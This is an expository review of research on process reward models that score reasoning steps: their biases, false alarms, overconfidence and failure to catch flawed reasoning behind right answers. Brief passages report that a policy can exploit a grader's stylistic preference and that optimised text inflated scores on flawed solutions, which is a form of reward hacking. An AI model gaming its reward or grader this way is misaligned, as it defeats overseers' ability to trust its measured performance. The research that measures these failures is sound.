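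Annotators disagree about how to mark the steps after a missed error. Under the guidelines for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, a step is wrong if it rests in any way on an earlier mistake, even if its own calculation is right. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, is more lenient. Its annotators accept a later step that only restates the current position, but reject one that uses the mistake to reach a new conclusion. Step 5 in the inequality solution is wrong under both rules, although it follows from the lines above it.

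Many PRMs have not learned either rule, because their training data stop at the first wrong step. Their scores for later steps are extrapolations. In case studies, *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) finds that a PRM trained to rank steps can give high scores to steps after a fatal error. A wrong solution can then get a high overall score if that score is the mean of the step scores or the score of the last step.

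The mix of training labels may also push scores up. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct, although nearly three-quarters of the steps are. Standard training fits each step's label separately. If a PRM cannot distinguish a correct step from an incorrect one, this training pushes its score toward the overall share of correct steps, well above a cut-off of 0.5.

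On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. The second figure is somewhat unfair to the PRM, because PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as wrong, and these make up about 27% of its wrong steps. But even if the PRM had passed all the redundant and circular steps, it would have passed about 58% of the other wrong steps.

Agrawal and colleagues then trained the PRM on pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that followed the same prefix. The share of wrong steps it passed fell from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from about 4% to 13%. Standard training with added examples reduced the share of wrong steps passed only to 67%, so most of the drop probably came from comparing paired steps. Not every PRM is biased towards high scores. GenPRM-7B, which generates its verdicts as text, rejected 74% of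 wrong steps but passed only 52% of correct ones.

### Scoring a step before the rest exists

Most PRMs read from left to right, so later text can't change a step's score. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues confirmed this for their PRM by changing the later text, which left the earlier scores the same up to numerical precision. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* notes that this suits a PRM that has to guide a solution while the policy is still writing it. The drawback is that the quality of some steps depends on what comes next, which their scores can't reflect.

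Suppose step 3 of the inequality solution had read "Consider the case w = x = y = z." That step is reasonable if the solver goes on to deal with the other cases. If the solver never does, the first error is the final claim that 3/4 is the maximum, and a high PRM score for step 3 would still be correct.

This explains high scores on early steps but not on the last step, because by then the PRM has the whole solution as input, including the gap.

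Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, tried to supply the missing context with a model that scores each step twice, once using the steps before it and once using the steps after it. A small learned component sets the weight of each score. Their example is a proof by induction, where the hypothesis appears in step 2 and the reasoning needed to judge it comes in steps 3 and 4. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the second score raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 24.6 to 30.2.

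They also found that the forward score was better on late steps and the backward score on early ones. Song and colleagues similarly found that ordinary PRMs, including the one from *Math-Shepherd*, caught late errors more often than early ones. Both results fit the idea that lack of context affects the scoring of early steps most.

However, some of the improvement may come from detecting wrong answers instead of finding faulty steps, because the backward pass starts with the final answer. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored more than twice as high on the same benchmark while processing steps only in forward order. Better labels and a stronger model seem to matter more than access to later steps.

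A high score on an early prefix may also be weak evidence that the final answer will be right. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared PRM scores with the share of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. Scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were usually too high, especially on hard problems and when weak models wrote the solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the solutions, the calibration error, or average gap between scores and success rates, was 0.10 on MATH-500 and 0.35 on harder problems from the AIME competition.

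Park and colleagues also used the scores, before the policy had written any steps, to choose how many solutions to sample for a 99% chance that at least one would be right. Their formula gives one sample only if the score is at least 0.99, and the original PRM scored that high on about 96% or more of the MATH-500 questions.

They call this overconfidence, which is accurate if the score is meant to be the chance of success. But the Qwen team trained this PRM to locate errors, and a solution with no steps has no errors. A score of 0.99 before the first step is therefore correct as a judgement of the steps so far, although it is badly wrong as a forecast of success.

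### Consistency and the question

A solution can be consistent, meaning that its lines agree with one another, without being valid, which also requires that its conclusion follow from the question. For example, in the fraction problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a solver might start with x/(3x + 7) = 2/5 instead of x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and then do the algebra correctly. Every later line would agree with the first, so a reader would need the question to find the mistake.

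Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models depend on the question by removing it, replacing it with an unrelated one, or changing its numbers, while keeping the solution the same. For a small PRM from the Skywork family, removing the question affected the scores least, replacing it had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had the largest effect, particularly on grade-school problems.

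They also used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B wrote eight solutions per question and an 8-billion-parameter PRM chose among them. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was as follows:

| Input to the PRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection (base policy alone) | 24.8% |
| Original question and solution | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 31.1% |
| Unrelated question and solution | 23.2% |

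The PRM kept about three-quarters of its benefit without the question. An outcome reward model tested the same way kept about 70%, so the pattern is not specific to step scoring.

Xu and colleagues infer that reward models mainly assess coherence and make little use of the problem statement. The result with the question removed is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Solutions usually repeat the facts they use, as x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 does, so a PRM can often recover most of the problem from the solution. If most of the eight solutions are based on a correct reading of the question, the question also does little to help the PRM rank them. Pairing the solutions with an unrelated question eliminated the whole benefit of selection, which could not have happened if the PRM ignored the question. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a PRM can rank solutions fairly well without checking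 that they answer the question.

### Eight edits and two PRMs

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) built on this work by making eight kinds of edit to questions and solutions from ProcessBench. They used GPT-4o to make the edits and filtered out those that had not worked as intended. Four kinds change only the wording. The others alter or remove the question, or insert a false assumption into the solution. The table gives the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

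| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make the steps shorter | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
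| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Remove the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The paper contradicts itself about swapped questions. Its main text says Skywork reliably penalises them, with the most common change around −0.8, while Qwen mostly keeps its scores high. In the table, however, Qwen's scores fall further than Skywork's. The table gives Skywork's changes a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores could have dropped by 0.8 or more. Exchanging the two columns would not fix the contradiction, because the limit would still be only about 35%. Until this is resolved, the data don't establish which PRM responds more to a swapped question.

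A caption also describes Qwen as missing the inserted assumptions, although its mean score change there is −0.78. The main text fits the table better, describing a sharp peak at −1 and a second group of scores that barely moved. A mean of −0.78 could arise if the PRM caught roughly four in five of the insertions.

The two columns are not directly comparable, because Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step score for Skywork. They chose these rules because Qwen's PRM locates errors and Skywork's estimates the chance of success. The difference matters most for the inserted assumptions. In one example, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to the solution of a remainder problem and leaves the rest unchanged. The new sentence is an error, so the lowest step score should fall sharply. But if the solution still reaches the right answer,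 its chance of success has hardly changed, so Skywork's small drop is defensible.

Changing the numbers in a question is a clearer test of both PRMs. One original question is about a man who lives 3 miles from work and walks there and back 5 times a week, for a total of 30 miles. In the edited question he lives 8 miles away and makes the trip 7 times, so the right total is 112 miles. The solution still uses the old numbers, so its first step and its answer are now wrong. Qwen's average score drop of 0.85 is close to what it should be, while Skywork's drop of 0.45 probably leaves many wrong solutions with substantial scores.

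### Is "fluency detector" a fair description?

*Reward Under Attack* says in its plain-language summary that current graders "act more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers". The changed numbers are strong evidence against this as a general description. That edit leaves every word of the solution as it was, so a pure fluency detector would return nearly the same score, but neither PRM did. Qwen's PRM also did better on the confident falsehoods in PRMBench than on any other type of error in the table above, which is further evidence against the description.

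The four changes of wording don't support the description either, because a perfect checker of reasoning would also give a reworded solution the same score. A better test would compare clumsily written but correct solutions with polished but wrong ones.

The evidence of a preference for style is better for the smaller Skywork PRM, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on its scores, and rewording the policy's solutions afterwards removed part of the gain. They also found that text optimised to raise this PRM's scores could do so on flawed solutions. These results show that a policy or an optimiser can exploit such a preference, but they don't show that it explains most high scores on ordinary wrong answers.

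"Consistency checker" fits the evidence better, but not perfectly. An unrelated question is the most blatant inconsistency, yet in the table it lowered both PRMs' scores less than changed numbers did. One possible reason is that training data contain many solutions with miscopied numbers but few that answer a different question.

### A late slip after sound work

A high mean score on a wrong answer can also be reasonable. Suppose a solver follows the correct proof for the inequality, finds that a = (1+√5)/2, and forgets to halve it in the last line, so the answer check rejects the solution. If the first eleven steps score 0.95 and the last scores 0.05, the mean is 0.875 and the minimum is 0.05. The PRM has correctly scored the wrong step low, and the mean correctly reflects that nearly all the work is sound. A developer who wants right answers should use the minimum or the last score instead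 of the mean, but retraining the PRM would not help.

The score of 0.736 for the answer 3/4 could in principle have arisen in a similar way. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues average the step scores in groups of three and penalize variation within a group. Under their formula, a fifteen-step solution with fourteen steps at 0.84 and one at 0.10 would score about 0.74.

The step scores suggest otherwise. The paper reports that they varied little from one step to the next, so the PRM apparently did not single out the unjustified assumption. The last line probably scored well too, though it should have scored zero, because this PRM was Park and colleagues' recalibrated version, which estimates the chance of success, and the solution had already given the wrong final answer, 3/4.

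The mean process score across all wrong solutions in the study was about 0.56. That average includes scores for both errors the PRM missed and correct steps that came before a mistake, so it does not measure how often the PRM was wrong.

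## Low step scores on unusual but valid solutions

A PRM can also give a low score to a solution whose reasoning and answer are both right. This can happen when the method is rare in the PRM's training data, when a step is exploratory or unusually long or short, or when the solver makes a mistake and then corrects it. It can also happen when the subject or the policy differs from those in the training data. Another possible cause is that correct steps received low Monte Carlo labels because the labelling model could not finish the solution from them.

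### A counting argument in place of algebra

Suppose a question asks for the value of

$$1\cdot C(10,1)+2\cdot C(10,2)+\dots+10\cdot C(10,10)$$

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The usual solution rewrites each term with an identity. A less common one counts committees. Both solutions below are valid, and the scores are invented.

| Step | Usual solution | Score | Counting solution | Score |
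|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k·C(10, k) = 10·C(9, k − 1) | 0.96 | The sum counts the ways to pick a committee from ten people and then a chair from the committee | 0.35 |
| 2 | So the sum is 10 × 2⁹ | 0.95 | Pick the chair first, in 10 ways. Each of the other nine people is then in or out, which gives 2⁹ ways | 0.70 |
| 3 | The answer is 5,120 | 0.97 | 10 × 512 = 5,120 | 0.94 |
| Product | | 0.88 | | 0.23 |

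The first step of the counting solution is correct, because a committee of k people has k possible chairs. But it simplifies nothing, and its purpose becomes clear only in step 2. A PRM trained mostly on algebra would have had few training examples in which such a step led to a correct answer. If its labels came from continuations, a completer with little training on counting arguments may also have failed to reach the correct answer from steps like this one.

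With a cut-off of 0.5, the product and the minimum both reject the counting solution, while the last step's score accepts it.

### How often PRMs reject correct solutions

One of the two rates behind a ProcessBench F1 score, the share of error-free solutions that a PRM passes, is a direct measure of false alarms. The PRM must pass every step, so a single false alarm fails the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues report these results, in percent, for the OlympiadBench problems:

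| PRM | Error-free solutions passed | First errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels | 41.3 | 12.7 | 19.4 |
| Trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s Monte Carlo labels | 93.8 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| Trained on human labels (PRM800K) | 87.3 | 35.7 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 85.5 | 55.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 82.0 | 67.9 | 74.3 |

The false-alarm rates for single steps are much lower. If every solution had ten steps and false alarms were independent, the PRM in the first row would reject about 8.5% of correct steps, and the one trained on human labels about 1.3%.

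F1 can hide false alarms because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. If the first PRM passed every correct solution and still found 12.7% of the errors, its F1 would rise only from 19.4 to 22.5. Even at 19.4, it scores higher than the PRM in the second row, which rejected just 6% of correct solutions. The last two rows show the same problem in stronger models, where the larger one has the better F1 but rejects more correct solutions, 18% against 14.5%.

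Harder problems alone don't explain the false alarms. PRM800K covers only MATH, yet the PRM trained on it rejected 10% of correct MATH solutions and 13% of correct OlympiadBench solutions. The PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels rejected 28% and 59%, which is consistent with the noise in Monte Carlo labels on hard problems. However, the second row shows that Monte Carlo labels don't always make a PRM reject many correct solutions, possibly because *Math-Shepherd* labelled easier problems, which its completer could finish more often.

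Step labels also depend on the completer. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used two completers to label the same 1,000 solutions, with eight continuations per step. The two gave the same label to only 79% of steps and agreed less on longer solutions.

Correcting the labels has not reliably removed the false alarms. Xie and colleagues followed their judge-based correction with a second stage, meant mainly for correct steps with low labels. This stage replaces a label with the PRM's own score when the two differ by more than a set amount, then retrains the PRM. Together the two stages raised F1 on OlympiadBench from 20.6 to 44.1, but nearly all the improvement came from finding more errors. The share of correct solutions that the PRM passed rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%. On Omni-MATH that share rose more, from 54.6% to 61.9%.

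The paper's example of a false alarm is not clear-cut. A solution converts 212 from base 3 to base 10 and correctly gets 23. The PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave that step 40.3 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 89.1. But the printed step reads 2 × 3² + 1 × 3¹ + 1 = 18 + 3 + 2, where the last term on the left should be 2. If the PRMs scored text containing that error, the lower score was partly justified.

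Conventional solutions can also get low step scores. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a textbook simplification of √242 to 11√2 whose last two steps scored 0.53 and 0.46. ProcessBench doesn't sort its correct solutions by method, so its figures can't show how much worse the unusual ones fare.

### Step length, subject and policy

The same paper describes two correct solutions to a problem about bags of coins. The final step has 31 tokens and scored 0.68 in one solution, and has 283 tokens and scored 0.12 in the other. The paper attributes the gap to a step-length bias, but the steps also differ in content. The short one only states the answer, while the long one solves an inequality and substitutes the result.

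In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test and found the opposite bias. They lengthened steps without changing the meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them, and scored both versions with the same PRM. The longer versions consistently scored higher, which puts concise valid steps at a disadvantage.

They then trained a second model to estimate the part of the score due to length, and subtracted it. When their PRM chose among 16 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 57.9% to 61.5%. The chosen solutions were also 41% shorter. The uncorrected PRM had evidently failed to select some short correct solutions.

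Zheng and colleagues call the bias pervasive, which seems too strong. When Tiwari and colleagues made the steps in ProcessBench solutions wordier, two PRMs' average scores fell slightly. The direction of the bias may depend on the step lengths in the training data. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* compares two PRMs from the RLHFlow project whose training steps averaged 47 and 58 tokens. Under the same search budget, the policy generated nearly twice as many tokens when guided by the PRM trained on longer steps.

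PRMs also tend to do worse on unfamiliar subjects. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that a PRM's scores correlated better with right answers on GSM8K and MATH, which were in its training data, than on other problem sets. The weaker correlation could come from missed errors as well as false alarms, so it doesn't show that the PRM was harsher on unfamiliar problems.

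The evidence on unfamiliar policies has the same limitation. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Llama-3.1-8B solved MATH-500 problems with a PRM guiding its search. The *Math-Shepherd* and RLHFlow PRMs gave worse results than majority voting, while results with PRMs from Skywork and the Qwen team improved with more compute. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that its text-generating PRM also works well on solutions by Gemma, a model from a different family. So PRMs often transfer poorly between policies, but not always.

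### Solutions that correct themselves

Many PRMs learn from data in which no step after the first error counts as correct. This made sense for short solutions, which seldom corrected an earlier mistake. Reasoning models now write long drafts in which they try an approach, notice a problem and go back. The fraction problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* is a small example.

| Step | Text | First-error rule | Rules that allow correction |
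|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | correct | correct |
| 2 | 5x = 6x − 7 | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | x = 7 | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | But 7/14 is not 2/5. The bracket gives 14, so 5x = 6x − 14 | wrong | correct |
| 5 | x = 14 | wrong | correct |

The first-error rule is consistent for labels on whole prefixes, as in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, but not when a developer reads a label as a judgment of an individual step. Step 4 is the best step in the solution, but a policy trained on these labels would learn to avoid it.

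The last column follows two rules from Yang and colleagues. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong. Under error cessation, a step that fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors is correct, as are the sound steps after it.

Existing PRMs were tested on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no errors and one with errors that the solver later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solutions correct.

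| PRM | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The drop is partly due to the first-error rule, under which a PRM should reject every solution in the second set. The Qwen PRM's 88% doesn't prove that it detects corrections, because it may have missed the errors. On a separate set of long solutions with labels for each step, it passed 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it passed were wrong. The Skywork and *Math-Shepherd* PRMs passed only 35% and 38% of the correct steps.

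Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model label steps under their two rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples. The PRM passed 81% of the correct steps, and 15% of the steps it passed were wrong. OpenAI's o1 helped label the test and also appears as the judge in their sample of training data, so the test may favour this PRM.

Adding labels after the first error improved answer selection only slightly, raising accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.0% to 79.2% with 64 solutions per problem. Adding the same number of labels from more solutions, each labelled only up to the first error, also gave 79.2%. This suggests that the later labels helped on MATH-500 mainly by increasing the total number of labels. But the comparison measures only the accuracy of the chosen answers, not whether the PRM scores corrections properly.

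In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied models that write a long draft and then a tidy final response. They scored 1,000 such pairs from two reasoning models with the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM. The two models' scores overlapped heavily on the drafts and separated more clearly on the final responses. The researchers attribute this pattern to the PRM's training on polished solutions, which rarely branch or backtrack. The result shows that the PRM discriminates poorly between drafts, but it doesn't show that the PRM gives valid steps low scores.

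Their own PRM learns a step reward from three scores: similarity to the corresponding step of the final response, quality as judged by GPT-4o, and coherence with the previous step. A softmax gives the highest score the most weight. This design may still penalise useful exploration, because an abandoned approach looks unlike the final response and dropping it changes the topic. For example, with invented scores of 0.9 for quality, 0.2 for similarity and −1 for coherence, the reward is about 0.52. A step of the same quality with a similarity of 0.9 and a coherence of 0 would get about 0.75.

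But backtracking isn't always useful. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a judge to distinguish errors from "reversion", in which the solver needlessly doubts a correct step and goes back. It applies these labels only to solutions that have passed the answer check.

### Failed attempts that help

Exploration matters even more for agents, policies that use tools such as search engines or code interpreters, because they often have to try something to find out whether it works. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 agent steps that people labeled +1 for effective, 0 for neutral or exploratory, and −1 for wrong. An error affects later steps only until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated subtask. Even in successful runs, between 4% and 14% of steps were wrong, depending on the task set. The language models tested as judges had trouble telling neutral steps from wrong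 ones, but they leaned towards positive labels overall, so judges are not always harsh.

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that general PRMs penalize exploratory actions in data analysis. In one example, an agent's code tries to read a column called "dataset", which the file doesn't have. The resulting error shows the agent that it needs to look up the real column names. Qiu and colleagues collected steps with failures like this from runs that ended in the right answer, and scored them with the Qwen team's largest PRM and two generative PRMs, ThinkPRM and a 32-billion-parameter GenPRM. The PRMs often gave these steps low scores, as if the runs could not recover.

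The plot of these scores supports the direction of the effect better than its size, and it includes only runs that succeeded. If most runs with such code failures end badly, a low score could still be a reasonable forecast. A low score is also defensible as a judgement of correctness, because the code did fail.

Their alternative, DataPRM, runs code to check the agent's work and scores each step 1, 0.5 or 0. A score of 0.5 is for errors the agent can correct after seeing the result. A language model assigned the training labels, and it agreed with people on 86 of 100 steps. The table shows accuracy on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, when each method chose among 4, 8 or 16 runs.

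| Method | 4 runs | 8 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM (32B) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 29.1% | 26.7% | 23.6% |
| DataPRM without the middle grade | 36.7% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

All the general PRMs did worse than a majority vote, including GenPRM, which had transferred to another policy in mathematics, and ReasonFlux-PRM, which was built for messy drafts. Penalizing exploration is probably not the main cause, because the middle grade added only 0.4 to 1.8 points, and DataPRM did much better than the general PRMs even without it. Qiu and colleagues found that general PRMs also miss code that runs without an error message but computes the wrong thing.

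For reinforcement learning, they give equal weight to the outcome and the average step score:

$$r_{\text{total}} = 0.5\, r_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where T is the number of steps. If the PRM's score for the final step differs from the outcome reward, the outcome replaces it. Suppose a five-step run gets the right answer and the PRM scores its steps 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The total would be 0.85, but the rule changes the last score to 1 and raises the total to 0.95. The rule cannot correct a false alarm at any earlier step, so the first step still costs the run 0.05.

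### What false alarms cost in training

A PRM that gives low scores to an unusual method can teach the policy to stop using it. Suppose GRPO samples four solutions to the committee problem, three using the identity and one using the counting argument. All four pass the answer check, so if the check is the reward, every advantage is zero and the reward favors neither method. If the reward is instead the product of step scores, the three usual solutions get 0.88 each and the counting solution gets 0.23, which gives them advantages of +0.58 and −1.73 respectively.

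In this example, the size of the penalty makes no difference because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the counting solution had scored 0.87, its advantage would still be −1.73. Real scores would also vary among the usual solutions, which would weaken the effect of a small penalty. But even a slight preference, if consistent, would still push the policy towards the usual method. Losing the unusual method matters if a later problem can be solved only that way.

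The evidence for this loss of variety is indirect. Qiu and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's next token is. After 200 training steps, entropy had fallen to about 0.12 with outcome rewards alone but stayed near 0.18 when they added DataPRM's scores. The share of problems the policy solved at least once in three attempts rose only when step scores were added. So step scores seem to have preserved variety in this case, but DataPRM was designed to tolerate exploration, and the comparison doesn't include training with a harsh PRM. Entropy is also a loose proxy for variety, because a policy can vary its wording while always using the same method.

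Qiu and colleagues also tested three filters that removed inconsistent or doubtful examples from the PRM's training data. When choosing among 16 runs, the PRM trained on unfiltered data reached 40.9%, against 39.3% to 40.0% for the filtered versions. With four runs, one filtered version did better, at 38.0% against 37.1%. They suggest that filtering discards varied but valid steps and makes the PRM too conservative. The differences are small, and the experiment didn't identify which steps the filters had removed.

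A more direct test would be to train three copies of the same policy, one with a PRM that gives unusual but valid steps low scores, one with a PRM that scores them higher, and one with only an answer check. Researchers could then count the distinct valid methods each copy uses on a fixed set of problems before and after training.

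## When the final-answer check is the one that errs

A final-answer check errs by accepting right answers that rest on invalid reasoning, and by rejecting right answers that are written in an unexpected form or don't match a wrong answer key. So when a PRM gives a low score to an accepted solution, or a high score to a rejected one, the PRM may be right.

### Two weighings for the wrong reasons

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its training data. Four coins with face values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 cruzeiros should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams respectively. One is counterfeit and weighs more or less than it should. The task is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance scale without weights that will identify it.

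The answer is two weighings. One weighing has only three possible results, so it cannot separate four suspects. Two are enough if the solver compares groups that should balance.

| 1 and 2 against 3 | 2 and 3 against 5 | Counterfeit coin |
|---|---|---|
| balances | not needed | 5 |
| tips | balances | 1 |
| tips | tips the same way | 2 |
| tips | tips the opposite way | 3 |

The policy's solution starts by weighing the 1-gram and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram and 5-gram coins. If all four were genuine, the left side would weigh 3 grams and the right side 8, so the right side goes down whichever coin is counterfeit, unless its weight is off by at least 5 grams. The result reveals almost nothing, but the solution draws a conclusion from each possible outcome. Its second weighing, the 1-gram coin against the 3-gram coin, has the same fault. The solution's final answer is 2, which the check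 accepts.

### Why the measured rates differ

Ye and colleagues had Claude judge 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct final answers. Their method, PROF, uses PRM scores to filter such responses out of the training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, however, found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500. The two studies used different problems, models and judges.

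A simple model from Ye and colleagues helps to explain the first two differences. Let α be the probability that the policy reasons validly, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

If ε is 5%, the share is 0.6% for a policy that reasons validly 90% of the time, 5% for one that does so half the time, and 31% for one that does so 10% of the time. The share rises because there are fewer sound solutions to outnumber the lucky ones, even though ε stays the same. MATH-500 is easy for many recent models, but Ye and colleagues used a fairly small policy model on Numina-Math, whose problems range from Chinese high school exercises to international olympiads.

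Other evidence suggests that flawed reasoning behind right answers is more common on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues checked right-answer solutions from one 7-billion-parameter policy by hand and found process errors more often on harder problem sets. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call solution hacking, in which a model guesses, searches or extrapolates at the step the problem was meant to test. Their panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On the easy mathematics problems, which included the lowest levels of MATH-500, it flagged only 0.5%. Among right answers to the harder problems, the rate ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

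However, some of these "hacks" are valid mathematics. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes that multiply to the target. A number has only one prime factorisation, so this proves the answer, and a high PRM score would be correct. The paper counts the solution as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory.

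The panel also missed 39% of the hacks that human experts had identified and flagged 17% of the solutions those experts had called clean. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but a panel with those error rates undercounts hacks only when the true rate is above about 30%.

The judge's standard can affect the result as much as the problems do. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. Eight of the errors were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. The other two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. A strict judge would count all 24 solutions as flawed, while a lenient judge that required only a valid argument for the answer would count two.

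*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a strict standard, counting a solution as flawed if its reasoning scores below 0.8. By that standard, 44% to 63% of the correct answers on GSM8K from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' annotators found a wrong step in only 11% to 20% of correct-answer solutions to the same kind of problem. The strict cut-off probably explains much of the difference.

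Claude may have applied a stricter standard than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in the MATH-500 study. Gemini also had a reference solution, and Rahman and colleagues found that judges given the right answer tend to accept flawed steps that lead to it. Difficulty and model strength alone could produce a gap of this size, but neither study ran both judges on the same solutions, so we don't know how much the judges contributed to it.

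### How often PRMs catch these cases

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each of 11 PRMs identified the error. The table shows the percentages for six of these PRMs, with the number of solutions from each problem set in brackets.

| PRM | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Average of the four | All 521 pooled |
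|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.0 | 18.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.3 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 26.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 42.9 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.9 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.6 | 76.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 65.6 |

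Every PRM except the two released Qwen models averaged below 40%. The average is a poor summary because the seven GSM8K solutions together count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so a single GSM8K solution moves a PRM's average by 3.6 points. Pooling all the solutions lowers Skywork's rate from 27.8% to 16.5% and widens the larger Qwen model's lead over the smaller one.

The better PRMs seem to find errors about as often when the final answer is right as they do overall. On Omni-MATH, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM found 55.2% of first errors across all flawed solutions and 56.0% in those with right answers. For the PRM trained on PRM800K, the figures were 29.8% and 28.2%. But a PRM that the Qwen team trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s Monte Carlo labels found 18.9% of errors on MATH overall and only 9.6% when the answer was right. One would expect this drop, because those labels measure the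 chance of success.

Language models used as judges also miss many of these cases. On the lucky guesses in PRIME, the benchmark of college-level science and engineering answers, Wang and colleagues report detection rates from 4.66% for CompassVerifier, a model built to compare final answers, to 45.92% for GPT-OSS-120B. These cases were bound to be hard for GPT-OSS-120B, because the benchmark's responses were selected using its own inconsistent verdicts.

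### Right answers that appear from nowhere

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model reaches right answers through bad reasoning. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with an answer check as the reward, and four annotators sorted the flaws in its solutions with right answers into six types.

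| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
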